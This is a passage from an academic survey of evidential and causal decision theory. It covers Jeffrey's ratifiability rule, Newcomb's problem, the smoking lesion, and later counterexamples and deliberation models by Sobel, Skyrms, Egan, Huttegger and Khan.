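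Jeffrey nevertheless says that the smoker would be foolish to quit and that "continuing would be the wiser move". He means only that, whichever gamble she is in, she should hope that she smokes. Causal theorists also recommend smoking, because it is better with either allele, so Jeffrey kept their answer but denied that it answered a question about what to do. He also says that there is "much to be said" for preferring quitting, as the better news. The two remarks are consistent only if she is ranking pieces of news when she prefers quitting, and hoping for an outcome with her genes held fixed when she prefers smoking.

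Newcomb's boxes are harder to treat in this way, because anyone can reach out and take one box or both. Jeffrey admits this and thinks it is why the puzzle is so bizarre. The agent has two obvious options, but the story implies that something has already settled which she will take. He compares Newcomb problems to the impossible staircase in M. C. Escher's lithograph *Ascending and Descending*, where every step looks possible but people who keep climbing arrive back where they started.

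In a note to the chapter, Jeffrey acknowledges that he had elsewhere accepted that Newcomb problems are decisions and that taking both boxes is the correct solution, and says that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". He held the new view for the rest of his life and presented it again, without the odds formula, in *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing*, published in 2004. Jeffrey finished that book the day before he died, according to Stadler in *Remembering Dick Jeffrey*.

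### Joyce's reply

Jeffrey's argument about the smoker depends on reading 0.9 and 0.5 as limits on what she can bring about. They could equally measure how often people with each allele end up smoking. If one in ten people with the bad allele quits, a woman who has the allele and firmly decides to quit may be one of them.

Joyce's reply, also from 2007, supports the second reading. He thinks an agent's beliefs about the acts immediately open to her are closely tied to the immediate causes of those acts. By deciding, she creates new evidence about what she will do, and this evidence can outweigh any correlation she knew about beforehand. Before she decides, the smoker may think she would have only a 0.1 chance of quitting if she had the bad allele. Once she decides to quit, she can put that chance close to 1. Jeffrey needed the probabilities of acts given alleles to be rigid, but on Joyce's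 view they are not.

Joyce relies here on an unusual account of decisions. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, he takes a decision to be a belief about what one decides, which the agent may justifiably form even without evidence. People who reject that account can still accept the weaker claim that a decision is good evidence about the act that follows, which Jeffrey assumed in 1983. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and that evidential decision theory gets them wrong.

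### A predictor one could build

The Escher comparison implies that nobody could ever face a Newcomb problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that people could face one with present-day technology. The predictor doesn't need to be very good. If it is right with probability R whichever choice a person makes, evidential decision theory favours one box when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

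which is true whenever R is above 0.5005. Jeffrey had made the same point by calling high accuracy a red herring, since a gap of 0.001 is enough. A predictor could do better than that by sorting people into categories, for instance by education and blood pressure, and looking up what people in each category chose in the past. Neal thinks that both boxes are clearly the right choice in such a case. Only a nearly perfect predictor would require something fantastic, namely a simulation of each participant's thoughts.

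Neal's argument counters Jeffrey's complaint about too much information. R is how often the predictor is right about people who take one box and about people who take both, but it does not show how many people make each choice. If R is 0.6 and half of the participants take both boxes, 60 per cent of those predicted to take both will do so. If four-fifths take both, the figure is 86 per cent. Jeffrey's formula needs this percentage to work out how likely the act is, but the percentage cannot be calculated from Neal's description.

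It is less clear how Neal's work bears on the argument about constancy. Neal requires that nothing a participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, noticeably changes her probability that the prediction is right given either choice. If she can meet this condition, her probabilities are rigid and the problem passes Jeffrey's test for a genuine decision. But by the same test she would have to regard her choice as promoting what is in the box, and she knows that it does not. The problem would then be a counterexample both to Jeffrey's account of causal belief and to his dismissal of Newcomb problems.

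The condition is hard to meet. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If the contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and she learns nothing more from her choice. Neal repairs the story by making her a newcomer who considers herself typical but hasn't heard what the other students think. Her choice is then evidence about theirs, and so about the prediction. Jeffrey could reply that her first leanings are already evidence of the same kind, so her choice will add less and less evidence as she makes up her mind, as in the urn case.

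Neal's participants can obviously take either one box or both, and Jeffrey had conceded the same about Newcomb's original problem. But he doubted whether Fisher's smoker had the power to quit, and even if a predictor of box choices is easy to build, that does not settle whether she can.

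## What critics found wrong with the verdicts

Jeffrey lost faith in ratifiability because of a case in which prisoners slip together in carrying out their choices, which Sobel found far-fetched. In 1986 Sobel published a more everyday counterexample, set in a cinema. Neither act in it is better in every state, so the agent cannot appeal to dominance. Several later objections to Jeffrey's rule also use problems without a dominant act.

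### Going for popcorn

A man watching a film wants popcorn, but he has decided not to go to the lobby because he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, if and only if there is popcorn to sell. He considers himself highly suggestible, and is nearly sure that he will change his mind and go only if the signal makes him. His going would therefore be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn, though it would not cause there to be any.

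Sobel ranks the four outcomes only in words, from very good to very bad. These numbers fit his ranking:

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the man's probability of popcorn is 0.01 overall, 0.95 if he goes and almost zero if he stays. The desirability of going is 9 and that of staying is about 0, so by the 1965 rule he should go. A causal theorist uses the overall probability of 0.01, which makes going worth −9.8 and staying −0.02. Sobel thinks staying is the only sensible course for someone who is nearly sure there is no popcorn.

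If the man supposes that he has finally decided to go, he will expect to find popcorn. Only something like a stroke or a passing truck could then stop him, and such accidents are unrelated to whether the vendor has popcorn. His probability of popcorn therefore stays at 0.95 whatever he does, so going is worth 9 and staying −1.9. If he supposes that he has finally decided to stay, but then finds himself walking to the lobby, the natural explanation is that the signal sent him. Going is again worth 9 and staying is worth about 0, so only going is ratifiable.

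A defender of Jeffrey might object that the man has changed his mind, which does not count as a slip. Sobel replies that the man could go intentionally without having decided to go. Even if the objection succeeded, and the man could learn nothing about the popcorn from a slip, Jeffrey's rule would still give him the wrong advice. Staying would then be ratifiable too, because after deciding to stay he would expect an empty counter whatever he did. But going would remain ratifiable, and it is the more desirable of the two. The rule does give van Fraassen's prisoners the right advice once their slips carry no information.

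A more promising reply is that if the man goes because he has worked through Jeffrey's test, the signal did not cause him to go, and his going is no longer a sign of popcorn. Sobel avoids this reply in another version of the story, where the manager predicts what customers will do and stocks popcorn accordingly. But in that version people who go nearly always find popcorn, so it is less obvious that the man should stay in his seat.

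Sobel also used the case against Eells's tickle defence. Going has the higher desirability at the outset. When the man notices this, he becomes surer that he will go, and so surer that there is popcorn. By the end he may expect popcorn whether he goes or not, so his act is no longer evidence of it. Deliberation has then removed the correlation, as Eells said it would, but the man still goes.

### Marking the states

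Skyrms gave ratifiability a precise definition in 1990 that does not mention slips. The user first lists the states K that the agent's acts do not influence and that, together with her acts, determine the payoffs. The expected utility of an act B, on the supposition that she does A, is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × des(B & K)

and A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

Skyrms's formula, unlike Sobel's, does not let the weights on the states change when the agent imagines deciding on A but doing B. Whichever choice a prisoner supposes he has made, he gives the other's acts the same weights in evaluating both of his own, as in Jeffrey's original example. So confessing is ratifiable and silence is not, however closely the prisoners' slips match. The smoker whose gene also causes relapses gets the right advice for the same reason. With the two alleles as the states, her figures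 are the same as those of Fisher's original smoker, and only smoking is ratifiable.

In Skyrms's version, the agent has to decide what belongs on the list of states. Fisher's smoker can include "I get cancer", since she thinks that smoking has no effect on it. Her neighbour, who accepts the medical consensus, must leave it out. If she included it by mistake, her calculation would be the same as the first smoker's and only smoking would be ratifiable. Skyrms's version therefore distinguishes the two women by a causal judgement that each makes before she starts calculating, whereas Jeffrey's distinguished them by what each would expect after a slip.

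Once she has made that judgement, she can weight the states by their plain probabilities and choose the act with the highest causal expected utility. Skyrms considers this the simplest way to find the right act, so ratifiability adds little. His result supports Joyce's claim that sound arguments from ratifiability presuppose causal decision theory. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* reaches a similar conclusion from the causal side, that the theory "needs no extra principle or extra screening procedure to avoid counterexamples".

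Skyrms did prove a result in the rule's favour. Suppose an agent becomes certain that she will do A, A remains ratifiable throughout the last stretch of her deliberation, and her probabilities of the states given each act change smoothly. Then no alternative has a higher causal expected utility than A when she becomes certain. If one did, it would also have had a higher expected utility on the supposition of A just beforehand, and A would not have been ratifiable.

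This guarantee would not satisfy Sobel. Both acts are ratifiable for the man in the cinema by Skyrms's definition. If he settles on going, he will by then expect popcorn, and going will have the higher causal expected utility. Sobel objects that the man should not have settled on going, given what he believed while still in his seat.

The definition also leaves some agents with no ratifiable act. In Skyrms's Mean Demon case, a demon predicts the agent's choice and arranges the state so as to hurt her:

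| | Demon predicted act 1 | Demon predicted act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

If she supposes she does act 1, she expects to lose 50 and thinks she would have lost nothing by doing act 2. If she supposes she does act 2, she expects to lose 100 and thinks she would have lost nothing by doing act 1. Contrary to Jeffrey's guess about such cases, her beliefs and preferences are not pathological, since she is in the same position as anyone playing a guessing game against a much better player.

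The agent might use a randomizing device, such as a coin, but the demon might predict that too, or even the outcome. Skyrms suggests that an agent who foresees the problem may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest expected utility by her present probabilities, though she knows she will regret it. In game theory, the corresponding condition defines an equilibrium, in which no player would want to change her choice on learning what it is.

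### Smokers with three options

Egan (2005) argues in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, published in its final form in 2007, that following her present probabilities can lead an agent to something much worse than regret. In Egan's best-known example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very much wants to stay alive. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, assigns pressing a value of 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and not pressing a value of 0. If Paul's present probability of being a psychopath is below 0.1, pressing has the higher causal expected utility, yet if he decided to press, he would expect to die.

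Jeffrey's rule does not help Paul. If he supposes he has decided to press the button, not pressing looks better by 90. If he supposes he has decided not to press it, he concludes that he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks better by 10. Neither act is ratifiable, although Egan and Wedgwood both think he clearly should not press the button.

*Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post about Egan's paper, describes a repair he considered. Under this repair, an agent should never choose an unratifiable act when a ratifiable one is available, and if none is, she should choose the act with the highest desirability. Paul would then leave the button alone, and Fisher's smoker would still smoke. Egan rejected the repair because of the Three-Option Smoking Lesion, a case he took from Anil Gupta.

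The agent can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Most people who choose cigars have a medical condition that would make cigarettes better for them and giving up both very harmful. Most people who choose cigarettes have a condition that would make cigars better for them, and they too would suffer badly without either. Non-smokers usually have neither condition and do best not to smoke. The following payoffs fit this description:

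| | Cigar smokers' condition | Cigarette smokers' condition | Neither condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigars | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Cigarettes | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| No smoking | −100 | −100 | 5 |

If she supposes that she has chosen cigars, cigarettes look better, and vice versa. Not smoking is the only ratifiable option. But if she is inclined to smoke and cannot decide what to smoke, not smoking seems to be the one option she should avoid. With these payoffs and the two conditions equally likely, not smoking has the highest causal expected utility only if she is at least 96 per cent sure that she has neither condition.

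*Problems for Decision Theories* defends the ratifiable choice. It argues that only the agent's final decision can be evidence of the condition, because if an inclination towards cigars indicated it, she could notice the inclination and switch to cigarettes. If Jeffrey's rule persuades her not to smoke, that decision is strong evidence that she has neither condition, so not smoking probably is best for her. Egan replied that a theory of rational choice should also let us criticize other people's decisions. It would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that she should have given up smoking, when her choice indicates that giving up would have harmed her.

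The defence works fairly well for Gupta's case because the people who follow the rule do well. They do badly in a similar case that Skyrms had published in 1984, which *Back to ratificationism?* retells with boxes. The agent may open a black box, a white box or neither, and a nearly perfect predictor has filled them as follows:

| Prediction | Black box | White box |
|---|---|---|
| She opens black | $2 | $1,000,000 |
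| She opens white | $1,000 | $1 |
| She opens neither | $0 | $0 |

Opening neither box gets her one cent, and it is the only ratifiable option, because whichever box she supposes she has chosen, the other looks better. Yet opening either box would get her at least a dollar if the prediction is right. The cent is attractive only to someone already almost certain that she will take it. If she thinks there is even a one in fifty million chance that she was predicted to open the black box, the white box is worth more than a cent to her.

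The post proposes that an agent's options are her possible decisions rather than her outward acts, and that remaining undecided is one of them. Suppose the predictor can foresee how strongly she leans towards each box but not which one she will open. If she leans to the white box with a probability of about 0.999, each box has an expected value of about $999, so she has no reason to regret her indecision. Remaining undecided is therefore ratifiable and far better than a cent, and a rule of choosing the best ratifiable option now gives sensible advice. One drawback is that an agent might dislike indecision, or someone might punish her for it. The proposal also works only if the predictor cannot foresee which box the undecided agent will open. Otherwise, she will still find only a dollar or two.

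By 1988 Rabinowicz had reached the more radical conclusion that stability, a property closely related to ratifiability, gives an agent no reason for or against any act. In 1985 he had thought it gave her at least some reason to choose an act. On his later view, Gupta's smoker has no reason to give up smoking merely because giving up is the only choice she would ratify. But Skyrms reports that Rabinowicz favoured choosing by present expected utility, at least where no act is ratifiable. By that rule, Paul should press the button if he currently thinks he is unlikely to be a psychopath, so anyone who shares Egan's judgement about the button will want a different theory.

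### Whether deliberation removes the correlation

Paul's difficulty would disappear if he could find out whether he was a psychopath by thinking about whether to press the button. In 1981 Jeffrey had relied on deliberation to provide this kind of information, but in Skyrms's model an agent facing Newcomb's boxes could stop just short of choosing one box. Huttegger attributes this to the assumption that the agent's probability of getting the million if she takes one box and her probability of getting it if she takes two converge only as she becomes certain of what she will do.

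In Skyrms's model, the final value of p, her probability of taking both boxes, depends on its starting value. Suppose the gap is proportional to p(1 − p) and equals 0.8 when she is evenly undecided. If p starts above about 0.9997, the gap is already below one in a thousand and she goes on to take both. From almost any lower starting point, p ends at about 0.0003, which means she has nearly decided on one box.

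Fisher's smoker would be left much less decided. Her gap is 0.068 when her probability of smoking is 0.62, and the two acts are equally desirable when the gap falls to about 0.05. If the gap shrinks in the same way, she stops deliberating when her probability of smoking is about 0.2. She is still undecided then, although she knows that smoking is better for her whichever allele she has.

Eells replied in 1984 that an agent who needed to act soon would not stay undecided. Huttegger objects that a sense of urgency is not among the beliefs and desires that evidential decision theory uses, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger instead drops the assumption about the gap between the agent's two probabilities of the million. In his model, these move towards each other for as long as she deliberates, whichever act she favours. When the acts become equally desirable, her choice is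 still evidence about the boxes, so she has more to learn and no reason to stop deliberating. As she continues, the gap falls below one in a thousand and taking both boxes begins to look better. She may lean towards one box at first, but she ends up certain that she will take both. Fisher's smoker would likewise end up smoking.

The model assumes that deliberation can uncover everything an agent's act would reveal. Huttegger accepts that it sometimes cannot, for instance if the agent believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. The agent then thinks that something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice, so she does not expect to be fully effective as an agent. Evidential and causal decision theory can still conflict for such a person. David Lewis argued that a decision theory should serve people who are only partly rational,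 but Huttegger thinks it fair to compare the two theories in their best versions.

An agent needs much less self-knowledge to change her preference in the medical case than in Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, her probability of getting the million is 0.8 higher given that she takes one box than given that she takes both, and she would have to remove nearly all of that gap before she preferred both boxes. The smoker has to reduce the corresponding gap only from 0.068 to just under 0.05, so deliberation could lead her to smoke even if it uncovered only part of what her act would reveal about her genes.

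Deliberation cannot make evidential and causal decision theory agree for an agent who is certain that the prediction is correct. In Skyrms's example, a benevolent demon rewards the agent only if she does what he predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. At first she gives a wrong prediction zero probability. If deliberation raised that probability, someone could buy a bet on a wrong prediction from her for nothing and then sell it back to her at a profit. Her probabilities for the demon's predictions given each act therefore cannot change, and the desirabilities of the two acts stay at 1 and 2. Yet if she becomes certain that she will do the first act, its causal expected utility is 1 and that of the second is 0. Skyrms concluded that no coherent model in which these conditional probabilities change smoothly can make the two theories agree from every starting point.

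Problems without a dominant act cause trouble even when the correlation disappears. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applied Huttegger's model to a woman who must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city she will be in and will wait for her there. Survival is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1. Staying and fleeing are equally desirable when her probabilities that Death is in Aleppo, given that she stays and given that she flees, add up to 0.9.

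If these two probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99 and approach each other at the same rate, both end at 0.5 and she becomes certain that she will stay. If they start at 0.01 and 0.85 instead, their sum is below 0.9 and she becomes certain that she will flee. In the version of causal decision theory that Khan takes from Joyce, deliberation ends with her probability of fleeing at 0.474. Huttegger's agent can match that only if the two probabilities approach each other less evenly and meet exactly when her probability of fleeing is 0.474.

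In Newcomb's problem, the agent's final probabilities make no difference to her choice because taking both boxes is better in either state, but in Death in Damascus they determine what she does. Khan notes that Egan's psychopath button case has a similar structure, so even if deliberation stopped Paul's choice of whether to press it from being evidence about himself, his decision could still depend on how deliberation had done so.
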